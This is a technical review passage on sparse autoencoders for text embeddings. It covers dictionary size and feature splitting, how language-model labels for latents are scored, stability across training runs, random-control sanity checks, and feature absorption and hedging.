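- **New latents.** The largest dictionary had latents for Lyman-break galaxies and for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models. Their nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionaries was the latent for luminous blue variables, which is unrelated in meaning. The match may come from the similar abbreviations LBG, LTB and LBV.

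The last case shows that a match alone is not evidence of splitting, because every latent has a nearest neighbour. A researcher also has to compare the latents' labels and the texts on which they fire.

Many latents stay nearly the same when the dictionary grows. At $k = 16$, more than 1,100 latents in the dictionary of 3,072 had matches in both larger dictionaries with cosine similarities above 0.95. The number fell sharply at higher $k$. The remaining latents did not form a clean hierarchy. If each larger dictionary subdivided the latents of the smaller one, matching the largest dictionary directly to the smallest would give the same groups as matching them through the middle one. Apart from small groups of up to about three latents, the two methods mostly agreed on less than 60% of the members. These dictionaries differ in both size and $k$, so either could explain the disagreement.

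The two settings do interact in splitting. Suppose an embedding model represents four kinds of storm, and each kind has a direction made up of a large shared part and a small part of its own:

$$x_i = 0.95\,c + 0.31\,e_i$$

Here $c$ is the general storm direction, $e_i$ is specific to kind $i$, and all these directions are perpendicular to each other. If each text is about one kind of storm and nothing else, three dictionaries are possible.

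| Atoms | Latents active per text | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ only | 1 | 0.10 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ | 1 | 0 |
| $c, e_1, e_2, e_3, e_4$ | 2 | 0 |

The first dictionary is coarse but not wrong. The second splits storms into specific latents and has no general one, while the third has both. The second and third can't be separated by how well they reconstruct the embeddings. Sparsity favours the second, but a user who wants to find all texts about storms would prefer the third. A larger dictionary may therefore lose broad latents as it adds specific ones.

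Splitting suggests that choosing a dictionary's size is partly choosing how fine its distinctions should be. The power law fits this view, since subtopics can be divided further and each division lowers the error a little. Some sizes are still worse than others, because a dictionary with no latent for Lyman-break galaxies or a broader related topic omits the subject rather than describing it coarsely.

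A dictionary can also be too large, though how much this matters depends on the data and on $k$. The toy experiment with $k = 4$ recovered all 22 features even though its dictionary had 128 atoms. But in the synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues, the TopK dictionary's match with the true features fell by more than half when the dictionary tripled in size.

The intended use and the amount of data help set reasonable limits on dictionary size. A search tool that filters by broad subject needs fewer latents than one that separates types of variable star. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that embeddings of general text would need at least two to three times as many latents as their dictionaries for single sciences. One can set an upper limit by requiring latents to fire an average of about 1,000 times each per pass through the data. With 1.9 million training texts and $k = 32$, this allows about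 60,000 latents.

When both broad and narrow latents are useful, a researcher can train dictionaries of several sizes, link similar latents across them, and then check the links against the labels. Nested dictionaries, which Lamsiyah and colleagues include in their survey, instead combine several sizes in one model.

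## Naming the features and testing whether they are real

A trained dictionary is a numbered list of directions without names. At five minutes per latent, one person would need about 680 hours to name 8,192 latents, so researchers use language models to write the labels. Users of a search tool eventually read these labels, which can be apt ("quality of life") or puzzling ("pandemic impact"), as the kidney-stone example at the start showed. A label fails if it misdescribes when its latent is active. It also fails if it describes this correctly but the latent doesn't match any feature of the embedding model. This second failure is harder to notice because the label appears correct.

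### Writing and scoring a label

O'Neill and colleagues use one language model to write labels and another to test them. For each latent, the procedure has five steps:

1. Find the five abstracts on which the latent is most active, and pick some random abstracts on which it is inactive.
2. Give both groups to the first model, GPT-4o, which writes a label for what the active abstracts share and the inactive ones lack.
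3. Draw three new abstracts at random from those on which the latent is active, and three from those on which it is inactive.
4. Show the second model, the cheaper GPT-4o mini, the label and one abstract at a time. It answers with a number from −1 (certainly inactive) to 1 (certainly active).
5. Calculate the correlation between these answers and the truth, coded as −1 or 1.

Suppose the second model gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 to the active abstracts and −0.9, −0.7 and 0.1 to the inactive ones. The correlation is then 0.83. The score of a single latent means little because it is based on only six texts, and a model that answers at random still ranks all three active texts above all three inactive ones in 1 case out of 20. The median over thousands of latents is much more informative.

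The early experiment with 31 million sentences used a cheaper test. GPT-4 wrote each label after reading up to 50 of the sentences that activated the latent most, and some that did not activate it. It then estimated what fraction of each group fitted the label, and the score was the fraction for active sentences minus the fraction for inactive ones. This penalises overly general labels, which GPT-4 often wrote. "Coherent, factual English sentences" might fit 100% of the active sentences but also 98% of the inactive ones, for a score of 0.02. A label such as "written in French" might fit 96% of the active sentences and 1% of the inactive ones, for a score of 0.95.

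This test needs two model calls per latent instead of six, and its author found that it agreed with human judgement well enough to compare training runs. But it covers only the strongest activations, so a latent can score close to 1 even if its label is wrong for most of the texts on which it is active. O'Neill and colleagues draw their test abstracts from all those on which the latent is active, which makes the test harder. Their correlations were much higher for astronomy than for computer science. Since the procedure was the same for both, the gap must come from the texts or the latents. Astronomy may score higher because it has more latents for named kinds of object, such as O-type stars, which are easy to recognise in an abstract.

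### What the strongest examples leave out

Both procedures base the label on the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Bouchacourt and Brison's medical dictionary has 3,072 latents, 64 of which are active on each text, so an average latent is active on about 5,100 of the 244,600 documents. MedGemma labelled each latent from five of these documents, five queries and two documents on which the latent was inactive. It then used the label to estimate how likely the latent was to be active on other texts. The table shows its average estimate on the training corpus, grouped by how strongly the latent was active compared with other latents on the same text.

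| Rank of the latent on the text | Average predicted probability |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.46 |
| 6–10 | 0.33 |
| 11–20 | 0.23 to 0.31 |
| 21–30 | 0.19 |
| 31–45 | 0.14 |
| 46–64 | 0.13 |
| Inactive | 0.06 |

The labels fit the strongest few latents on a text much better than the rest. Some weak activations may only correct small reconstruction errors, in which case no label would fit them. In other cases the label is probably too narrow. The latent labeled "venous thromboembolism prevention" was also active at 0.39 on a question about preventing aortic aneurysms and at 0.33 on an article about preventing Alzheimer's disease. It may respond to disease prevention in general, and its label may mention blood clots only because its five strongest documents did. The label "pandemic impact" could have a similar origin, since studies of the pandemic often measured its effects on people's quality of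 life.

The obvious remedy is to show the labelling model texts from the whole activation range. The choice of inactive examples also matters. Suppose a latent responds only to texts about kidney stones. If the inactive examples are random medical texts, the label "kidney disease" would pass because it separates the two groups. Inactive texts about other kidney conditions would show that the label is too broad. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label as well supported only if it passes tests of this kind and separates the latent from similar ones. They rate the evidence as moderate if the label predicts activity on unseen texts, and as weak if it fits only selected active examples.

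### Whether labels hold for other texts

Bouchacourt and Brison wrote all their labels from one medical corpus, CURE, and then scored the same labels on five other corpora. They counted a latent as active on a text only if it was among the 20 strongest for that text, so the scores leave out the weaker 44 of the text's 64 active latents. They also excluded every passage from an article that had supplied an example for the label. For comparison, they labeled the original coordinates of the embeddings and the units of a model that had the same contrastive training but no sparsity and no extra units. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual activity.

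| Corpus | SAE latents | Units without sparsity | Original coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE (source of the labels) | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| MIRIAD | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Bioinformatics | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Medical sciences | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| NFCorpus | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Biology | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The labels lose between a quarter and a half of their correlation on the new corpora, but they remain better than labels for the original coordinates on every corpus. Given one active and one inactive text, the predicting model assigns the active one the higher probability about 74% of the time on CURE and 62% to 68% of the time elsewhere, compared with 50% for guessing. These results show that the latents keep part of their meaning, but the accuracy is too low to trust any single label on an unfamiliar collection.

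The correlation of 0.44 is lower than those O'Neill and colleagues reported, but the results are not directly comparable because MedGemma is a much smaller predicting model than GPT-4o. With the same labels and texts, the correlation on CURE was 0.48 when Gemma 3 made the predictions and 0.36 when Qwen 2.5 did, so part of the low score reflects the predicting model's mistakes.

Bouchacourt and Brison also described each latent by the words that were unusually frequent in its top texts. On CURE, the predicting model did as well with these keywords as with the written labels (0.44 for both), but scored only 0.31 when shown the top texts themselves. Perhaps many of these latents respond mainly to the vocabulary of a subject, in which case a written label adds little to a few typical words.

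Five medical experts did much better than the language models. For each of 30 latents, they read its label and one passage, then judged on a four-point scale whether the latent would be active on that passage. Half of the latents were. The experts' averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30 passages, with a correlation of 0.81. In all three errors, they judged an active latent to be inactive.

However, the study scored 2,379 latents on CURE, and the 30 were drawn at random from the 60 with the best automatic scores. The result therefore covers only the top 2.5% of labels. Choosing by score also favours latents whose labels scored well through luck. With three active and three inactive texts per latent, about 119 of 2,379 meaningless labels would get a perfect ranking by chance, twice as many as the 60. The experts' accuracy makes it unlikely that luck explains most of the top labels, but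 it doesn't measure how good a typical label is. The sample is also small, and 27 out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 73% to 98%.

Tests with equal numbers of active and inactive texts also make labels look more useful than they are in practice, where an average latent is active on only about 2% of texts. Suppose a reader recognises 80% of the active texts, as the experts did, and wrongly accepts 5% of the inactive ones. Among 10,000 texts, the reader would correctly accept 167 and wrongly accept 490, so only a quarter of the accepted texts would actually activate the latent. The experts wrongly accepted none of 15 inactive passages, but even with a true error rate of 5%, they would get that result almost half the time.

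### Agreement between training runs

A perfectly predictive label still doesn't show that the latent is a feature. For example, "kidney problems" would exactly describe the merged latent for kidney stones and kidney disease mentioned earlier. One way to look for such artefacts is to train again from different random weights and see which latents return. Since the order of the latents is arbitrary, an algorithm first pairs them one to one so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. For two dictionaries of $M$ atoms, the agreement is then

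$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} |\cos(w_i, w'_{\pi(i)})|$$

where $w_i$ is an atom of the first dictionary and $w'_{\pi(i)}$ is its partner in the second.

The best-known negative result comes from Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on activations from the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared between two runs if its encoder weights and its decoder weights both matched it to the same latent in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For a dictionary four times as large, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in an average run had no counterpart in any of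 the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents had poor labels, but some had very good ones. For example, a latent for definite articles and other words typical of legal language had a label score of 0.91, while its partner in the other run responded to punctuation. A good label therefore doesn't guarantee that a latent will reappear in another run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features that the model uses.

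Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that much higher agreement is possible. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on a different part of Pythia 160M and got an average similarity of 0.80 with TopK. About 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. A language model compared the labels of 20 pairs from this group and rated their similarity in meaning at 8.3 out of 10 on average, against 1.7 for the least similar pairs. But Song and colleagues chose the settings of each type of SAE to maximise agreement, so ordinary runs will agree less. Their dictionary was also half as large, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries agree more.

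The two studies also contradict each other on which type of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, while Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent of seven types. The studies used different layers and chose the settings differently, and either difference could explain the conflict. This evidence alone doesn't justify choosing TopK for stability.

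A latent that appears in one training run but not in another may be an artefact, a surplus copy, or a real feature that the other run had no room for. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data with 80 known features. Each true feature had a close match in the dictionary, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the agreement between runs was only 0.77. The surplus latents can settle on different directions in each run, which lowers the agreement without affecting the correct latents. With 80 latents for 800 features, the match with the true features fell to 0.75 and the agreement to 0.60, because each run could represent only some of the features.

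Agreement also depends on how often a latent activates. In the Pythia dictionary, the average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. Low agreement on rare latents may therefore reflect too little data as much as a problem with the method. This matters for text embeddings because the collections are usually small.

Neither study used text embeddings. The closest evidence for text embeddings comes from O'Neill and colleagues, who compared dictionaries of different sizes and found that many latents recurred almost unchanged. Some methods aim to make training runs agree. Archetypal SAEs, developed for vision models, do this by constraining the atoms geometrically, although Song and colleagues caution that this may reduce what the dictionary can represent.

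Runs may agree because they all learn the same mixture of features, as discussed earlier. High agreement also means little if the runs started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that all SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same random weights, so matches between them may partly come from that.

### Random controls

If a dictionary that cannot contain the right features still scores well on a test, a good score on that test is weak evidence for any dictionary. Researchers have checked tests for this problem with two kinds of control, one that randomises the network under study and one that randomises parts of the SAE.

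*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on networks with random weights had label scores similar to those for trained networks in several settings. This is plausible because a random network still processes real text. If an untrained embedding model gives every word a random vector and averages them, the result still reflects which words the text contains. An SAE could find latents for French or for astronomy in such averages. A readable latent may therefore reflect the statistics of the texts and little of what the embedding model learned. Repeating the SAE training and labelling on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the score remains without training.

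*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) applies the second kind of control to SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one control, the atoms stayed fixed in random directions and training adjusted only the encoder. In another, the atoms could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a third, the encoder's directions stayed random, while training adjusted the atoms and the activation thresholds. The table shows the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents. The last two columns come from tests with outside annotations and with interventions, described in the following sections.

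| SAE | Share of variance explained | Accuracy of the best single latent as a classifier | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model described 200 latents from a fully trained SAE and 200 from an SAE whose atoms stayed near their random start, then predicted each latent's activity on 100 texts. Its predictions were 90% accurate for the first SAE and 88% accurate for the second. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features, though they present this as a criticism of the tests and not of SAEs in general.

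In the first two controls, the encoder learns freely and decides when a latent is active. Labels and classifiers depend only on activity, so these controls show that a latent can have a readable pattern of activity without having the right atom, but not that random latents are readable. The third control comes closer to testing that, and only about 30% of its latents had a label accuracy above 70%. Labelling therefore does separate learned patterns of activity from random ones, at least on average.

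The restriction is also loose enough for an atom to move a long way towards a real feature. An atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. This reply is only partly successful, because tightening the restriction made little difference. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a perpendicular similarity of only 0.31, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

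Trained SAEs usually outperformed the controls, though only slightly, so it is too strong to say that the controls "match" them. Across two language models and three runs per setting, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of single-latent classifiers and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four kinds of SAE on synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When all features were equally frequent, three kinds explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, while TopK found 99.9%. When frequencies were very uneven, TopK found 43% and the others found 7% to 9%, mostly the frequent ones. This is another case of good reconstruction with the wrong features, but the test is severe because $k \log(m/k)$, from the theory of random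 directions, is about 102 here, slightly more than the number of dimensions even before multiplying by its constant. In the earlier example with 1,024 dimensions, it was less than a third of the number of dimensions, so such failures may be less common there.

The closest test of these controls to embedding models is a small comparison on CLIP's internal layers, where researchers looked at images that activated trained and random SAEs. Some trained latents were clearer, but many in the middle layers were ambiguous. For text embeddings, the original coordinates in Bouchacourt and Brison's study are a useful baseline, but they are easy to beat because they are not sparse. A random dictionary with a trained encoder would be a harder baseline to beat, and adding it would take one more run of about 15 minutes with the recipe given earlier.

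### Outside annotations

One weakness of language-model labels is that the model invents the category after seeing the examples. Using annotations made beforehand avoids this. The usual method, sparse probing, takes texts already labelled for a property, finds the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without that property, and trains a simple classifier on that latent alone. Korznikov and colleagues used professions, product reviews and their sentiment, natural languages, programming languages and news topics. The middle column of results in the table above shows scores on this test, where guessing would give 0.50.

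The best of many latents can classify texts well by chance. If 73,728 latents gave random yes-or-no answers about 100 texts, about three of them would be right at least 70 times. Testing the chosen classifier on new texts removes this kind of luck, but among tens of thousands of random directions, some may really point roughly towards a broad topic. Broad categories such as languages are therefore a weaker test than narrow ones, which a random direction is unlikely to match.

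Training made a clearer difference on one layer of Gemma. The best single latent of a trained BatchTopK SAE classified 81% of texts correctly, compared with 76% for the best control. Using five latents raised these figures to 90% and 83%. This gain suggests that many of these properties are spread over several latents, even in a trained SAE.

Annotations also provide a way to rank dictionaries when reconstruction error is misleading. In the protein-model experiment described earlier, a small centred dictionary matched the annotations better than a much larger uncentred one. Text collections often come with similar labels, such as subject codes, dates, authors or languages, so this check is easy to run on embeddings. A match is evidence that a latent corresponds to a real feature, but a latent without a match may still correspond to one that nobody has annotated.

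Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a classifier built on latents should be compared with one built on the original vectors. If logistic regression on all 1,024 numbers in a vector detects a property that no single latent detects, the embedding contains the property but the dictionary has not captured it in one latent.

### Interventions

The remaining test changes a latent and observes the effect. To change the code from $f$ to $f'$ without also removing the reconstruction error, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference:

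$$x' = x + W_d(f' - f)$$

Replacing $x$ with the decoder's output would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of imperfect reconstruction.

The editing score in the table of controls comes from facts about cities. The researchers take the activation for "Paris" and replace some of its latents with those for "Tokyo", using a training procedure to choose which ones. A good edit makes the language model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages the success rates for the intended change and for everything that should stay the same. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, because it leaves everything else intact but never makes the intended change.

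On this reading, the score of 0.55 for fixed random atoms is hardly better than no edit. On a later layer of Gemma, all the SAEs, trained or not, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could not distinguish between them there. But the SAE whose atoms stayed near random directions remains a problem, since it scored as well as the fully trained one on the earlier layer. Because each edit can use many latents at once, a group of them can produce the change even if none corresponds to "country" by itself.

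A successful edit also doesn't prove that the model normally uses the latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, in which a direction combines a component that tracks a concept but has no effect on the output with one that affects the output but is normally inactive. Editing along this direction changes the output through a route the model doesn't normally use. Conversely, removing a feature that the model uses can have no effect because another part of the network carries the same information.

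Adding $\delta$ times an atom $d_j$ to an embedding $x$ changes its inner product with any other embedding $y$ by exactly $\delta\,(d_j \cdot y)$. Some documents will rise in the ranking even if the direction is random, so a change in ranking is not by itself evidence that the latent is a real feature. A meaningful test is to check whether the documents that rise fit the latent's label, and whether they fit it better than the documents that rise after a random edit of the same size. An edit can be useful without passing this test, but its usefulness doesn't show that the latent is a real feature.

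The table sets out what each test can support for a text-embedding dictionary.

| Test | Claim that a good result supports | What could still be wrong | Evidence on text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity on new texts | The label describes when the latent is active | The latent may mix features, and the label may fit only strong activations | O'Neill and colleagues; Bouchacourt and Brison |
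| The same test on another collection | The label is not specific to the training texts | The same faults may carry over | Five medical corpora |
| Agreement between runs | The latent does not depend on the random start | Every run may learn the same mixture | Only dictionaries of different sizes |
| Untrained embedding model as a control | The latent reflects something the model learned | The SAE may still represent it wrongly | None in these studies |
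| Partly random SAE as a control | Learning the dictionary improved the result | The learned atoms may still be wrong | Only comparisons with original coordinates and units without sparsity |
| Outside annotations | The latent follows a property that people defined beforehand | A broad property may match by chance, and most features have no annotation | None in these studies |
| Interventions with random edits as a control | Changing the latent has the predicted effect | The edit may work through a group of latents or an unusual route | Edits of search queries, without this control |

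## When features occur together

A latent can have a label that looks accurate and reappear in every training run, yet fail to activate on thousands of texts that fit the label. It can also activate on texts about a second topic that the label does not mention. Both faults often arise because features occur together. Some features form a hierarchy, so that every text with the child feature "dogs" also has the parent feature "animals". Economics and government are positively correlated, although neither implies the other. Many unrelated topics are negatively correlated, so a text about one is less likely than average to be about the other.

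The sparse model can learn the wrong latents even when the sparsity and non-co-occurrence assumptions hold. This happens in the derivations below, where each text has at most two features and their directions are perpendicular, so both assumptions hold.

### Absorption: one latent in place of two

Let $a$ be the direction for animals and $d$ the direction for whatever is specific to dogs. A text about cats has the embedding $a$, and a text about dogs has $a + d$. An SAE with two latents could use these settings, where $\delta$ is any number from 0 to 1:

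| Latent | Encoder weights | Atom | Activation on a cat text | Activation on a dog text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | $a - \delta d$ | $a$ | 1 | $1 - \delta$ |
| Dog | $d$ | $d + \delta a$ | 0 | 1 |

The rebuilt dog text is $(1-\delta)a + d + \delta a = a + d$, so the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. The penalty is different. If 20% of texts are about other animals and 5% are about dogs, the average sum of activations is

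$$0.20 + 0.05\,(2 - \delta)$$

which falls from 0.30 at $\delta = 0$ to 0.25 at $\delta = 1$. Training therefore has a reason to raise $\delta$ however small the penalty is and however rare dogs are. At $\delta = 1$, the dog atom contains the whole animal direction and the animal latent no longer fires on dogs. This is absorption.

The derivation comes from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which lets the dog atom grow longer than 1. This makes the atom's activation, and therefore the penalty on it, smaller than it would be at length 1. With atoms of length 1, the activations on a dog text sum to $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which still falls from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. TopK does not penalize the size of activations, but it creates a similar incentive because using one latent instead of two for a dog text frees a place for another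 latent, which can lower the error.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) analyzes which dictionaries are stable once training has found them, and reaches a compatible result. Parent and child features are unstable unless their directions coincide, and absorption makes them stable by turning them into mutually exclusive categories. The two latents above end up representing "animals other than dogs" and "dogs", which never occur together. Counting how often latents fire together may therefore seem to confirm the assumption that features do not co-occur, because training has removed the evidence against it.

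### The four-feature experiment

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each, with strength 1 whenever present. They trained an SAE, with four latents and an L1 penalty, on 100 million inputs. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

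The researchers then let feature 1 appear only when feature 0 was also present, keeping feature 1's overall frequency at 5%. The atom for feature 0 was still correct, but its latent stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs that contained feature 0. The atom for feature 1 became the sum of the directions for features 0 and 1. The latents for features 2 and 3, which were still independent, remained correct.

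Two variations were closer to real data. In one, the strength of the parent feature varied. In the other, the child feature appeared without its parent 5% of the time.

| Variation | Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent varies in strength | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
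| Child sometimes appears alone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

In the first variation, the child's atom supplies about 0.78 of the parent feature, and the parent latent adds only the rest. The parent latent still fires on some inputs with both features, but at 0.22 instead of the true strength of 1. This partial absorption matters for embeddings because users often rank texts by activation. A text entirely about dogs could rank far below one that mentions an unspecified animal in passing. The second variation shows that a strict hierarchy is not necessary either.

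The same fault appeared in language models. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B had a latent that fired on most tokens beginning with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the first latent's, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing this component from the "short" latent removed nearly all of the latent's effect on the model's spelling answers.

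Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Raising the number of active latents reduced absorption, but the first-letter latents then fired on more tokens that began with other letters. The measured rates are probably too low, since the test counted only cases where none of the main latents fired and a single other latent clearly replaced them. These tests used tokens and spelling, so they do not give a rate for text embeddings. But topics form many hierarchies, and the derivation applies to any vectors that contain hierarchies.

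### Hedging: two features in one latent

Absorption requires a latent for both features. When one of them has no latent, squared error alone can cause a different fault. Suppose a single latent fires at strength 1 exactly when feature 1 is present. Feature 2 has no latent, and is present in a share $q_1$ of inputs with feature 1 and a share $q_0$ of inputs without it. The SAE can produce only two reconstructions, one for each group of inputs. The squared error is lowest when each reconstruction equals the average of its group:

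$$\text{feature 1 absent: } q_0 d_2, \qquad \text{feature 1 present: } d_1 + q_1 d_2$$

The offset $b_d$ has to provide the first average, and the atom has to provide the difference between the two. The best atom therefore points along

$$d_1 + (q_1 - q_0)\,d_2$$

and contains some of feature 2 unless the two features are uncorrelated. This mixing is hedging. The table applies the formula to the probabilities used by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, where feature 1 is present in 25% of inputs.

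| Relation between the features | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Feature 2 in the atom, per unit of feature 1 | Squared error with the true atom | Squared error with the mixed atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Hierarchy (2 implies 1) | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.109 | 0.108 |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.144 | 0.143 |

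The single-latent SAEs in the paper behaved much as the formula predicts. With independent features, the atom was correct and the offset contained 0.2 of feature 2. With a hierarchy, the atom and the encoder weights both contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. This is slightly more than 0.2 because a real latent can also fire more strongly when both features are present. With a negative correlation, the feature 2 component was negative.

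A stronger L1 penalty helped only with the positive correlation. In that case, hedging makes the latent respond to inputs that have feature 2 alone, and the stronger penalty discourages those extra activations. A coefficient of 0.1 removed the hedging, while 0.001 did not. In a hierarchy, feature 2 never appears alone, so there are no extra activations to penalise. A negative component does not cause extra activations either. Adding a second latent completely solved both correlated cases, even with the low penalty.

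For text, the formula means that if a dictionary has a latent for government but none for economics, its government atom will probably contain some economics. The low-$k$ experiments described earlier produced similar mixtures for a different reason. In those experiments, the SAE had enough latents but could not activate enough of them at once.

### Why changing the width does not solve both problems

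To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, then continued training it both with 64 new latents and, in a separate copy, without them. If an old atom contained a component of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that component. To compute the score, they projected the change in the old atoms onto the new atoms, averaged the lengths of the projections, and subtracted the same quantity for random directions.

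None of the dictionaries tested, which ranged from 128 to 65,536 latents, had a score of zero. Scores were much higher at 4,096 latents and below. In one case on Gemma-2-2B, a single added latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets. The theory predicts this kind of related feature.

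The trend with width is stronger evidence of hedging than a nonzero value alone. Trained atoms and random fluctuations in training both tend to lie in directions where the data vary a lot. The two could therefore overlap somewhat even without hedging, and comparing against random directions would not fully correct for this.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the features | One implies the other, or nearly always does | Any correlation |
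| Latents available | Both features have one | One feature has none |
| Cause | Pressure for fewer or smaller activations | Squared error |
| Effect on the affected latent | The atom is right, but the latent is silent or weak on some texts | The atom and encoder weights both contain part of another feature |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

A dictionary can have contaminated and incomplete latents at once, and widening it can replace one fault with the other. Suppose a small dictionary has a latent for storms but none for hurricanes. Its storm atom is contaminated. It points partly towards hurricanes, because many texts about storms mention them. In a larger dictionary, hurricanes get their own latent and the storm atom becomes correct, but the storm latent may now be incomplete, no longer activating on texts about hurricanes.

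### Feature families in scientific abstracts

The best evidence of co-occurrence in text embeddings comes from the feature families of O'Neill and colleagues, each made up of a general parent latent and several narrower child latents. To find these families, they took the latents with the most accurate labels and counted how many abstracts activated both latents in each pair. They divided each count by how often one of the two latents fired, and discarded values of 0.1 or less. They kept the strongest links that connect the latents without forming loops, and pointed each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. When they removed the parents and repeated the procedure, they found smaller families within the larger ones.

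If the parents are more general topics, children should fire with their parent much more often than with each other. The table gives the ratio of these two rates and the share of latents that belong to a family whose overall label predicts activity well.

| Abstracts | Active latents | Dictionary size | Parent–child rate divided by child–child rate | Share of latents in a well-labelled family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
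| Astronomy | 16 | 3,072 | 10.99 | 36% |
| Astronomy | 32 | 6,144 | 11.75 | 31% |
| Astronomy | 64 | 9,216 | 6.87 | 24% |
| Computer science | 16 | 3,072 | 2.44 | 23% |
| Computer science | 32 | 6,144 | 3.50 | 30% |
| Computer science | 64 | 9,216 | 1.22 | 41% |

The astronomy families have a clear structure, but the ratio is much lower in computer science. At a ratio of 1.22, the children fire with each other almost as often as with their parent. A second measure, which accounts for activation strength, shows the same difference. In the two smaller computer science dictionaries, latents in the same family were about as active together as latents from different families (ratios of 0.89 and 1.07). In astronomy, they were three to six times as active together. One possible reason is that machine-learning papers often combine several methods and applications, while astronomy papers more often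 concern one kind of object.

This only partly supports the non-co-occurrence assumption, which requires that features with overlapping directions seldom occur together. Sibling topics probably have overlapping directions because they share a parent. They seldom occur together in astronomy, but they often do in computer science.

Families cannot show how common absorption is, because the procedure links only latents that fire together. It would miss a parent that never fired on its child's abstracts. Because the threshold is low, a latent could also fail to fire on most of a child's abstracts and still count as its parent.

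### Clusters of latents that fire together

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied co-occurrence in SAEs for the language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b. For each pair of latents, they divided the number of tokens on which both fired by the number on which at least one did. This measure favours pairs with similar frequencies. If an animal latent fires on 25% of texts and a dog latent fires on 5%, always alongside the animal latent, the measure is 0.2, whereas dividing their co-occurrences by the dog latent's total gives 1. The method is therefore better at finding groups of latents with similar frequencies than groups in which a general latent fires alongside more specific ones.

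Most latents belonged to no cluster, and only a small fraction fired together more often than chance would predict. Clusters became smaller and rarer as the dictionary grew. Many other pairs fired together less often than chance, which could reflect either absorption or topics that exclude each other.

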